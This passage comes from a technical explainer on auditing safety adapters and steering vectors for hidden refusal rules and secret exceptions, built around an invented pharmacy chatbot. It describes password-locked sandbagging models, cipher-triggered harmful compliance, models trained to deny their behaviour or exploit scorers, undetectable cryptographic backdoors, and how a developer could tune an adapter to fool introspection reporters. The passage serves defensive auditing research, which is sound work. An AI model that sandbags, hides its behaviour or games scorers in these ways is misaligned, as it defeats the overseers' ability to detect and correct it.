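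The category closest to a safety rule has 28 "sandbaggers", models that hide an ability. Each answers questions on one subject correctly only when the prompt contains a password. A quarter of the training examples are wrong answers on that subject, with no password or a fake one. Another quarter are correct answers on it with the real password, and the remaining half are correct answers on other subjects. A dosage ban with a secret exception would have the same structure, except that the pharmacy's chatbot would refuse where these models give wrong answers.

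Shenoy and colleagues tested the reporters on models that other groups had designed or that differed sharply from the training set. On AuditBench, an auditing agent found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

In another test, more relevant to hidden exceptions, the team taught nine models a cipher, then trained them on 317 harmful requests and answers written in it. The models behaved normally in plain English but complied with encrypted harmful requests. A summarising program turned the reporter's answers into five guesses about each model, and the team repeated this five times. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of the runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run.

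The reports described the loss of refusals but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues are not surprised, because the ciphers' names appeared only in the users' messages, which the models were not trained to generate. The name of the pharmacy's favoured manufacturer would also appear mainly in customers' questions, so a report might omit it too. But the reporter can describe some of the conditions that trigger a behaviour. Its training labels included sentences such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead", so an exception for a whole type of request might be easier to recover than one for a particular name.

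The UK AI Security Institute had produced two sandbagging models for an earlier contest in which ten detection methods failed. With the introspection adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not underperform. If these rates are taken at face value, one such claim roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. But the reports typically named a subject and a password in the style of the training set, and neither matched the real behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the two models may share incidental features with the training set, and they had no harmless models of this size for comparison.

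A safety adapter may hold many bans, and reporters work less well on long lists. One test model had 52 habits, all of which served to get high scores from an automated scorer. Across 100 questions, the reporter revealed 16 of them, compared with two when researchers questioned the model without it. The reporter never revealed the goal behind the habits.

### Invented reports

The examples used to train an adapter to report learned behaviours nearly always contain something to report. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has none of the kinds of behaviour their introspection adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to report behaviours from its training set anyway. The problem is worst on the unmodified base model.

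Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested self-reports from eight versions of Qwen3 14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. The share of answers that reported the true behaviour ranged from 100% to zero, depending on the behaviour and the fine-tuning settings. Where it was close to zero, more than 95% of the answers named a wrong behaviour. An auditor with one unfamiliar adapter can't tell whether its self-reports are mostly right or mostly wrong.

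The choice of training models affects a reporter's output. When Shenoy and colleagues included the harmless role-players in training, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the reporter had learned a bias towards reporting harmless behaviour. Similarly, a reporter trained only on bans could report a ban in every adapter.

Overly broad reports also count as correct in the published scores, though this kind of error matters most for a safety rule. Shenoy and colleagues tell their grader to accept "I sandbag on math problems" as correct for a model that sandbags only in number theory. By that standard, "I refuse medical questions" would be a correct report of a rule that only bans giving doses.

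Asking about specific behaviours may help. Shenoy and colleagues trained one version of the reporter partly on yes/no questions about whether the model had a stated behaviour, and it answered more than 90% of them correctly. An auditor could give such a reporter a list of possible bans, as in the forced-choice test for activation oracles. However, two overlapping bans are probably harder to tell apart than two unrelated quirks.

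Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a new reporter for each audited model. Their method, SAR, computes the average difference between the model's activations on its own training prompts and on neutral prompts. It then trains a LoRA adapter that keeps the activations pointing in that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. Another loss term keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, so a model trained to switch into French reports this without switching. SAR produced some true reports for all seven behaviours and about half as many invented ones as the introspection adapter did.

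SAR needs the training data, which the auditor could also read directly, so it is most useful when a model has learned something broader than its data, as some of the test models had. After narrow training, they misbehaved in ways that their training examples did not make obvious, and SAR's reports reflected this misbehavior.

### Changes that nobody chose

Goel et al. and Shenoy et al. wrote their labels from the behaviours they had chosen to implant, but a safety adapter's unwanted prohibitions have no such label. The pharmacy's developers would describe their adapter as "refuses questions about doses" and might not know that it also refuses questions about sunscreen.

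In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues took their labels from measurements instead. They downloaded 213 adapters from the public repository Hugging Face, 121 for Qwen3 14B and 92 for Gemma 3 12B. Judging by their names, the adapters range from medical questions to Occitan and pirate talk. A few are research models with implanted behaviours, so some of the changes in the collection were deliberate.

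The team gave each adapted model and its base model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a language model scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). If e_c is the average score in category c, the shift caused by adapter Δᵢ is

Δe = e_c(M ⊕ Δᵢ) − e_c(M)

A rise of at least 0.08 counts as riskier, a fall of at least 0.08 as safer, and any smaller change as unchanged. The labels are sentences such as "I became slightly riskier when handling cyberattacks and malware."

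The models became riskier on average in many categories, but both families became safer on copyright. In many categories, the adapters also differed from one another by more than the average shift, so the auditor can't predict a particular adapter's effect from the average.

Yoshida and colleagues tested the standard kind of reporter and a new design, DAIA. In a standard reporter, each adapted matrix outputs Wx + ΔWx + BAx, where x is the input and B and A belong to the reporter. The reporter's own term depends only on x, so it cannot process the audited adapter's contribution at that matrix. DAIA takes that contribution as a separate input:

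h = Wx + B[A₁ LN(Wx) ; A₂ LN(ΔWx)]

LN rescales a list of numbers to a standard range, and the semicolon joins two lists end to end. The design works only if the adapter is still separate from the base weights, as a LoRA safety rule normally is.

The table gives the reporter's percentage accuracy in identifying whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, with Qwen first and Gemma second. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the same model's activations and produces no text.

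| New in the test | Most common training label | Probe | Standard reporter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 64.6 / 53.7 | 66.4 / 50.9 | 71.6 / 52.7 | 72.6 / 60.6 |
| Categories | 43.7 / 45.0 | 64.8 / 64.7 | 62.1 / 60.9 | 66.9 / 61.2 |
| Both | 48.4 / 51.0 | 45.0 / 47.1 | 47.0 / 43.6 | 56.3 / 51.9 |

The last row is the closest to a real audit, in which both the adapter and the forbidden subject may be unfamiliar. There the standard reporter did worse than giving the same answer every time. DAIA beat this baseline by eight points on Qwen but only one on Gemma, and the tests used just 12 and 9 new adapters respectively. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores show no clear practical advantage over a probe, but a reporter can also give an explanation. Reporters trained to write accounts of 200 to 300 words wrote better ones than models without a reporter in every test, though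 quality fell on new categories.

All 1,523 requests were harmful, so "safer" in these labels means only that the model refused more of what it should refuse. A model that had also stopped answering harmless questions about sunscreen would get the same label. An auditor could extend the recipe to unwanted prohibitions by running each adapter on harmless questions sorted by subject, counting the refusals that the base model did not make, and using those counts as labels. This requires a full behavioural test of every training adapter, which is worthwhile only if there are many more adapters to audit afterwards.

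### Reading the difference on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens, which did better on average than two verbalizers at identifying bad-advice training, needs no labels and no trained reporter. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced it after noticing that narrow training changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that training. The method works as follows:

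1. Run the base model and the changed model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At the middle layer, subtract one set of activations from the other for each of the first five tokens.
2. Average the differences at each position to get a vector δ.
3. Use a form of Patchscopes to turn δ into a list of likely words.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the changed model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, at the greatest strength that still gives coherent text.

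One test model had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences. The steered model wrote "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The word list for the same model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The team tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice, six played the game Taboo, and one expressed a love of cats. None had learned a rule about refusal. An agent built on GPT-5 received the word lists and steered answers, could send five further prompts to both models, and then described the training. It correctly identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had no access to the differences but could send 50 prompts. The first agent gave a correct detailed description for 30%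 of the models, and the second for 1%. The broad standard was easy to meet for a model trained on false facts, because naming the subject was enough, so "medicine" would count as correct for the pharmacy's adapter.

Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the part of the changed model's activation that lies along δ with the base model's value:

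h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_changed, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

P keeps only the component along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. In all three small models tested, the replacement made predictions worse on the training documents, so the bias was helping there. On ordinary text, predictions improved for Qwen and Llama, as they should if the explanation is correct. They became slightly worse for Gemma, but replacing other directions had a similar effect, so the Gemma result is uninformative.

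More varied training data weakened the trace, as the explanation implies. When the researchers added 4,000 samples of web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts, the traces became much fainter, and in the Llama model they fell to the background level. With equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2 out of 5. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama, which may explain part of the weakening. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

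This is a problem for auditing a well-made safety adapter. To stop a dosage ban from spreading to other subjects, the pharmacy's developers would mix many ordinary questions with normal answers into the training data, which is likely to hide the ban from this method. An adapter trained only on refusals should be easier to read. If the adapter has a gate, as in *CLEAR*, the gate should stay nearly closed on ordinary web text and shrink the difference, so the auditor would have to hold it open.

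### What a missing report means

A reporter requires a large collection of adapters with known effects, all made for the pharmacy's base model, but takes little effort to use afterwards. The Activation Difference Lens requires only the base model, the changed model and some text. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model in the subtraction with an earlier version that had not yet had any chat training, their agent did about as well. That could help an auditor who can't obtain the exact base model.

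The Activation Difference Lens and a reporter also fail differently. When the lens finds nothing, the word list and steered answers look much like those of an ordinary model, but varied training data may be hiding a rule. A reporter that misses a rule usually describes a different one, so the auditor gets no sign that anything is missing. Varied training data may be less of a problem for a reporter, since DIT worked on adapters trained to stay close to the base model except after a trigger. But those adapters came from the same source as the ones used to train the reporter.

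A reporter is also less likely to mention a behaviour that was already in the model it was trained on. Shenoy and colleagues implanted two AuditBench behaviours either before or after training the reporter. The rates of correct reports for the two behaviours were 22% and 26% when they were implanted after training, but 8% and 10% when they were implanted before. If the vendor's base model already discourages dosage advice, a reporter trained on it may treat that as normal and leave it out.

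Shenoy and colleagues have published their introspection adapters, so a dishonest developer could exploit these weaknesses by adjusting a safety adapter until the introspection adapters' reports about it look harmless. The AuditBench models had learned to deny their behaviour when questioned, which is easier to overcome than training aimed at the introspection adapters themselves.

As with a verbalizer, the auditor can guard against invented reports by attaching the reporter to the base model and to several unrelated adapters, then asking each the same questions. A ban that appears much more often in reports on the pharmacy's adapter than in the other reports is a good one to test first.

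## Finding what is forbidden by testing behaviour

To test a suspected ban, the auditor has to run a behavioural audit, which means sending the model chosen inputs and inferring the rule from its responses. This works the same way for soft prompts, steering vectors and LoRA adapters, and it directly measures which requests are forbidden. But it covers only the requests and settings the auditor thought to try.

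### Comparing answers with the rule off and on

The forbidden set includes requests that the base model refuses anyway, so the auditor needs two runs. If F_off is the set of requests refused without the rule and F_on is the set refused with it, the rule's own contribution has two parts:

added = F_on \ F_off, removed = F_off \ F_on

The backslash means "without the members of". The procedure is as follows:

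1. Collect requests like those customers send, and add harmless ones on neighbouring subjects.
2. Run every request with the rule off and on, and keep all other settings the same.
3. Label each answer as a refusal or not, and record the requests whose label changed.
4. Group the changes by topic.
5. Write a candidate rule, a sentence that predicts which requests the stored rule makes the model refuse.
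6. Write new requests close to the boundary of the candidate rule, predict the answers, and run them.

Model outputs are usually partly random, so some labels will change by chance. Comparing two runs with the rule off shows how many.

The table gives invented results for the pharmacy's dosage ban, from 1,000 customer questions.

| Topic (invented data) | Questions | Refused, rule off | Refused, rule on | Newly refused | Newly answered |
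|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses for adults | 150 | 6 | 141 | 135 | 0 |
| Doses for children | 100 | 12 | 97 | 85 | 0 |
| Side effects | 150 | 5 | 38 | 34 | 1 |
| Sunscreen and cosmetics | 100 | 0 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Obtaining drugs illegally | 50 | 46 | 39 | 1 | 8 |
| Prices, opening hours, delivery | 450 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The ban mostly works, but the chatbot now also refuses 27 harmless questions about sunscreen and cosmetics and nine about shopping. It also answers eight questions about obtaining drugs illegally that the base model refused. Checking only the total number of refusals, which rose from 69 to 351, would have missed those eight.

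Suppose nearly all the refused sunscreen and price questions contain "how much" or "how many", so the auditor's candidate rule is "refuses any question about an amount". The auditor tests this with new dosage and price questions, 40 of each with "how much" and 40 of each without. Suppose the chatbot refuses all 40 dosage questions that contain "how much", but only 22 of the 40 that don't, such as whether a parent can give a toddler two spoonfuls. It also refuses 31 of the price questions that contain "how much" and one of those that don't. The stored rule evidently responds to the wording as well as the subject, so it forbids some price questions and lets through nearly half of the dosage questions phrased in other ways.

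Auditors have to make the comparison question by question because a vector can shift the model's behaviour in opposite directions on different requests. In Braun's tests on datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, steering raised the average score for the intended behaviour but lowered it for 29% to 43% of individual samples.

Answers are hard to label when a model evades a question without openly refusing. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of Chinese models that avoid political questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating an official account. A search for "I'm sorry" would miss all of these, so the researchers use a language model as the judge, with twelve categories of refusal. The pharmacy's chatbot could likewise answer a dosage question with a friendly paragraph about what ibuprofen is for. The auditor should label such evasions separately.

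### Letting a language model propose the rules

An auditor with thousands of changed answers may want a language model to group them and write the candidate rules. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for any change to a model. The system groups prompts by meaning and collects responses from the original and changed models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a sentence on how they differ. Another model then uses that sentence to score single responses to new prompts by which of the two models it thinks wrote them. The system keeps the sentence if these scores distinguish the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of sentences tested.

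None of the tests involved a refusal rule. In one, the researchers used a hidden instruction to give a model one of 36 personas, and the system identified the persona in every run. In another, they edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about the capital of Albania. The edited model brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, though a standard yes/no questionnaire showed almost no change.

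A third model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The system found no differences across 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, but about ten across 50 groups of prompts that asked for completions about people and other entities. Detecting the side effect therefore depended on the choice of prompts. Pope and colleagues also warn that the system may miss rare failures because it looks at typical responses. A sentence that passes the system's test can describe several differences, and some of them may be wrong. For example, "Refuses dosage questions and recommends a pharmacist" could pass even if only one half were true.

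*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a similar method that starts from 1,000 real user prompts. A language model lists the differences between the two responses in each pair, and the program clusters them and summarises each cluster as a hypothesis. The researchers test the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. For the pharmacy, the natural source of prompts would be its own chat logs.

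Without a test of this kind, most of the proposed rules could be wrong. Existing search methods driven by language models tend to report a pattern after finding a few striking examples. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the false discovery rate of these methods, the expected share of reported patterns that don't exist, was often between 40% and 95%.

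To control the rate, they spend half the queries on proposing patterns and the other half on testing them. Each pattern needs a precise opposite, such as "the chatbot refuses at most 5% of sunscreen questions". The test gives a p-value p, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the opposite were true, which they convert into an e-value:

E = κp^(κ−1)

The tester fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. If the pattern doesn't exist, E averages at most 1, so a large value is evidence for the pattern. If the tester allows for up to K candidates and sets a target rate α, they can accept the k candidates with the highest e-values when each of those e-values is at least K/(αk).

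Suppose the pharmacy's auditor has 20 candidate rules and wants at most 10% of the accepted ones to be false on average. To accept five, the auditor needs the fifth-highest e-value to be at least 20/(0.1 × 5) = 40. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50, which is high enough, while 0.001 gives only 16. The 10% limit holds even if candidates overlap, such as "refuses dosage questions" and "refuses questions about children's doses".

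The stricter standard lowered the number of true patterns found by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, recovers some of these by basing the threshold on the number of candidates actually tested instead of a maximum set beforehand. If the auditor had allowed for 40 candidates and tested 20, the threshold in the example would be 80 with the older method and about 40 with DISCO. However, DISCO must limit the search to rough bands of evidence when choosing what to test next.

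### Refusal discovery

All these methods need a supply of prompts, and an unexpected ban may lie outside it. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, get the topics from the model itself. They define refusal discovery as identifying the full set of topics that a model refuses to discuss. Their method, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, relies on prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Each cycle has three stages:

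1. Ask about a seed term, at first just "a sensitive topic", and begin the reply with words such as "Okay, I should avoid the following topics:". Keep the first ten terms the model lists.
2. Remove terms that closely match ones already found, judged by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Have the model write six requests for help with each new term, then send it those requests. If it refuses at least half the time, count the term as forbidden and add it to the seeds.

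At the end, another language model merges the terms into topics. The crawled model then ranks them by repeatedly choosing the more sensitive of two topics.

The researchers tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training data cover 36 topics. They report that it found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model directly what it refuses to discuss found 28 with fewer prompts, so prefilling added little on this model.

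Both methods missed six topics, including requests for recommendations, limits on style and length, and users sharing a dream or a challenge. Most of these are ways of talking to the model rather than specific subjects. An early version of the crawler tested each term with fixed questions such as "What do you think of [topic]?" and missed more refusals of this kind. Having the model write its own requests helped the crawler find more of them.

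A dosage ban also depends on what the customer asks for, so the crawler could easily miss it. If only two of the model's six requests about painkillers asked for a dose, the chatbot would refuse just those two, and the crawler would record painkillers as an allowed topic. The auditor could lower the refusal threshold or start from seeds such as "how much medicine to take". The auditor would also need to crawl the base model and subtract its list, because the crawler doesn't separate added refusals from those the base model already had.

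Prefilling made much more difference on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model. The researchers put the opening words into the model's written reasoning, and the crawl found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, protests, human rights and other subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party restricts discussion. Asking directly had not revealed this group of topics.

Among 300 responses, half of them refusals, 96% of the refusals had empty reasoning, meaning the model ended its reasoning as soon as it began. But only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. The rest included short harmless answers and longer ones that followed the official Chinese position. When the team forced empty reasoning on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three. Empty reasoning can therefore help auditors find forbidden topics, but it rarely causes a refusal by itself.

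The crawler cannot show whether a developer intended a refusal. It also needs prefilling, which most commercial interfaces didn't support when Rager and colleagues wrote their paper, but an auditor with the pharmacy's file and the base model can prefill freely.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examines scenarios on which models disagree and finds that OpenAI's o3 refused outright much more often than the others. The same approach could test a stored rule by comparing the chatbot with and without it. Requests on which the two versions disagree are in the added or removed set, so testing similar requests is a good way to map the rule's boundary.

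Refusals can be hard to describe even after someone has found them. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on five of eight biomedical benchmarks. On two of them, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as physiology and how drugs act on receptors. That pattern did not hold on a benchmark of rare diseases, where the model refused nearly all cases of inborn metabolic disease and far fewer cases of autoimmune disease in adults. On a fourth benchmark, the researchers read the refused questions and found no pattern. If the pharmacy's auditor derives a candidate rule from chat logs, the auditor should also test it on questions from another source, such as calls to the shops.

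### Testing for wrongful refusals

Standard tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, use safe prompts that sound dangerous. OR-Bench is a collection of such prompts, and XSTest pairs its safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar form. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran both tests and two other prompt collections on 21 open models. The table gives OR-Bench results for four of the models.

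| Model | Harmful prompts given unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so neither predicts the other. An auditor who finds that the pharmacy's chatbot refuses a lot cannot tell from this whether it refuses the right things. The measured refusal rate also depends on the test. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but 4.22% on XSTest.

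These figures describe whole models, but in *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) measured what a single refusal vector adds to Qwen 2.5 7B. The vector cut compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, and full answers to harmless prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. When partial answers to harmless prompts are also counted, the fall was only from 95.3% to 88.4%. Much of the damage was therefore that partial answers replaced full ones, which an audit that recorded only "refused" or "answered" would have missed.

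General tests contain few questions about sunscreen, so the pharmacy needs its own tests. *Aletheia* (2026), a decision support system for clinicians, provides a useful kind of boundary case. Its dosage ban is ordinary program code that refuses a message only if it contains both a sign of a request and a sign of danger, such as a drug dose. A check for doses alone would block a harmless note like "gave 500 mg ceftriaxone at 0600, creatinine now 180". A pharmacy customer might similarly write "My doctor put me on 400 mg, do you stock those?" The chatbot should answer, but a rule learned from examples full of drug doses may well make it refuse.

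### What a clean test run proves

*Aletheia* tested its code on 21 new messages. The code refused the nine it should have refused and passed the other 12. But even if its true rate of wrongful refusal were 22%, all 12 harmless messages would pass about one time in 20.

The general rule follows from a short calculation. If each test independently fails with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

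p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After n clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the pharmacy's chatbot correctly refuses 3,000 dosage questions in a row, it could still answer one in 1,000. With a million dosage questions a year, that is up to 1,000 answers that the ban should have stopped. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, states the same result as the number of tests needed. Detecting a failure of frequency ε with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε random tests.

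The tests must be independent. An auditor who writes 30 questions and has a language model reword each one 100 times gets 3,000 tests, but if the chatbot treats all the rewordings of a question alike, they count as only 30 independent tests, and the bound is 10%. The bound also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, so a sample of typed English questions gives no guarantee for voice messages transcribed from Polish.

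### Why a hidden exception escapes the bound

Suppose the rule has an exception for one manufacturer's painkiller, and one dosage question in 50,000 names it. A random sample of 3,000 questions has only a 6% chance of including one that does. The auditor would need a sample of about 150,000 for a 95% chance. The bound of one in 1,000 is still true, since the exception affects far fewer questions than that. But if the manufacturer then runs an advertising campaign and one dosage question in five names the product, the chatbot will answer 20% of dosage questions, even though nobody has changed the rule.

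Srivastava proves that better statistics can't solve this problem. Let ε be the share of test questions that trigger the exception, δ the share after deployment, and L the difference in failure rate between questions that trigger it and those that don't. For any way of estimating the deployed failure rate from m random tests, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With δ = 0.2, L = 1, ε = 1/50,000 and m = 3,000, this is about 4.7 percentage points. This is because a rule with the exception and a rule without it give identical answers in most test runs, so no estimate can be right for both rules.

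Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't necessarily help. If the triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs, each new question has the same small chance ε of hitting one, regardless of the earlier answers. The chance of finding any trigger in m questions is at most mε.

If the exception depends on a manufacturer's name, however, the auditor can work through the pharmacy's product list. Asking for the dose of every medicine on the list might take a few thousand questions, and it would expose the exception however rarely customers mention the name. The same approach works for other conditions that someone can list, such as cities, dates or loyalty-card levels. It fails if the trigger is, say, one particular 12-digit number, because there are a trillion possibilities.

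### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A developer with enough skill could make the trigger impossible to find in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their method uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid signature and, if there is one, gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

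Even an auditor who can send any input to both the original and the altered classifier cannot feasibly find one on which they differ. Comparing a clean version of a rule with a suspect one is a test of this kind. An auditor who has seen working triggers still can't make a new one. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the auditor has realistic computing time and sees only outputs. Someone who examined the model's internals might notice the code that checks signatures.

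Goldwasser and colleagues' second result removes that last assumption, but only for simpler models. In a method called random Fourier features, the program picks random features of the data and trains only the weights that combine them. An attacker who tampers with the random choices can plant a backdoor that no efficient test, including spectral methods, can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. A similar result for random networks with one hidden layer assumes that another problem, sparse PCA, is hard.

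Neither result concerns a language model with a stored rule. A plain steering vector adds the same numbers to every request, so it has no obvious place for a signature check. A large LoRA adapter has more room for one. Srivastava adds a result in which someone uses secret information to construct the triggers after the tests are over. This result relies on a similar assumption, that there are trapdoor one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret).

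*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common way to install a backdoor, in which the attacker influences training only through the examples' labels, can't provide this kind of secrecy. For instance, the pharmacy's developer might label dosage questions "refuse" unless they name the favoured product, and then train in the ordinary way. If the model learns the exception, an auditor with as many labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training and get a model that recognises the exception equally well. The developer therefore can't use this method to install an exception that is too hard for such an auditor to learn.

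Kaneko planted triggers that depended on a secret key in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the results were consistent with the proof. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the auditor's recovery of the trigger rose together as the number of examples grew. When the key turned the task into a problem that cryptographers consider hard, both stayed at chance level.

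The theorem assumes that the auditor already has a labelled sample that includes triggers, but an auditor who has never thought of the manufacturer has no such examples. Kaneko suggests that they come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or from incidents after release. The theorem also doesn't cover developers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, tamper with the randomness of training, or design training inputs around a secret key.

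### Varying the deployment settings

A forbidden set depends on the whole running system, including its settings, so a test result under one group of settings may not hold under another. The most obvious setting to vary for a steering vector is its strength. Joad and colleagues found that their advice direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse every test prompt at strength 100. They also tried lower strengths, and the table gives the percentage of prompts refused at each.

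| Strength (α) | Prompts that deserved refusal | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 29% |
| 30 | 98% | 82% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Steering at strength 10 therefore improved both figures, but at strength 60 it made the model useless. An auditor who measured only the refusals the rule should produce would see almost no difference between the three settings.

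The numerical precision of the base model can matter as much. Companies often quantise models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Rager and colleagues crawled R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1-70B that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. At full precision it refused none of ten politically sensitive groups of topics, but with 8-bit weights it refused all ten. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving the 8-bit one to customers, a problem it fixed by April 2025. The pharmacy's auditor should test the quantised model that customers will use.

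Refusals also vary with language. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, while the other three models refused almost none in any language. The differences are small, and the models had no added rule. A dosage ban learned from English examples might be too weak in another language, so the auditor should translate both the dosage questions and the harmless ones.

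The written instructions around a rule also affect what the model refuses. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken input under three system prompts, and the share of harmless requests that the same model wrongly refused varied noticeably with the prompt. A prompt that urged scrutiny raised refusals in some models and had little effect or lowered them in others, so the auditor can't predict which way a prompt will shift them. If the chatbot writes out its reasoning, that is another setting to test on and off, because *Beyond a Single Direction* found that the reasoning affects refusal separately from the activations.

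There is little evidence on how conversation length affects these rules. Pope and colleagues' system judges only single exchanges, and they list longer conversations as future work. Longer conversations are worth testing because a soft prompt sits at the start of the input, and every later message adds tokens that compete with it for attention. A gate or condition that takes the whole conversation as input may also respond weakly to one dosage question after many messages about opening hours. The auditor can ask the same question as the first, tenth and fiftieth message, and can also split it across messages by naming the medicine early and asking "how many of those?" much later.

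Finally, the auditor has to keep any other vectors or adapters switched on during the tests, since a vector for an unrelated trait can weaken refusals. When Aravindan and colleagues added a corrigibility vector to Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%, though they didn't combine the vector with a stored safety rule.

Testing every combination of settings quickly requires a large number of tests. Three strengths, five languages, three conversation lengths and two groups of adapters make 90 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 270,000 tests. If the auditor instead draws the settings for each test at random, in the proportions customers will meet, 3,000 tests without a failure bound the failure rate for that mixture at one in 1,000. A combination that makes up 1% of the mixture would get only about 30 of those tests, so its own failure rate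 could still be 10%.

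## How audit methods score when the hidden behaviour is known

An auditor who finds no hidden exception in the pharmacy's chatbot can't tell from the audit alone whether there is none or the audit methods missed it. To learn how often a method misses hidden behaviour, examiners need test models in which they planted the behaviour themselves, so they can check each audit report against the known answer.

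*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a test of this kind with human auditors. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scorers used in AI training, then had four teams investigate it without telling them its objective. Three teams found the hidden objective. Such tests are hard to repeat because auditors are scarce and a team that has seen the answer can't take part again.

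### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with a language model agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. It used 56 test models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The behaviour closest to a safety rule is a concern for animal welfare that leads the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals.

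The team implanted every behaviour in two ways, each time with a LoRA adapter of rank 64:

- **Demonstrations:** they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents:** they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who observe the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. A system prompt later tells the model that it is PRISM-4.

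Many of the resulting models confessed their hidden behaviour when asked. To stop this, the team collected confessions, had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained a second adapter. They used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate the rewritten replies, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the first release, KTO cut the confession rate from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for models trained on demonstrations.

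The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the test model and set that model's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten descriptions of the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. The team ran the agent 16 times on every test model with each of 13 sets of tools.

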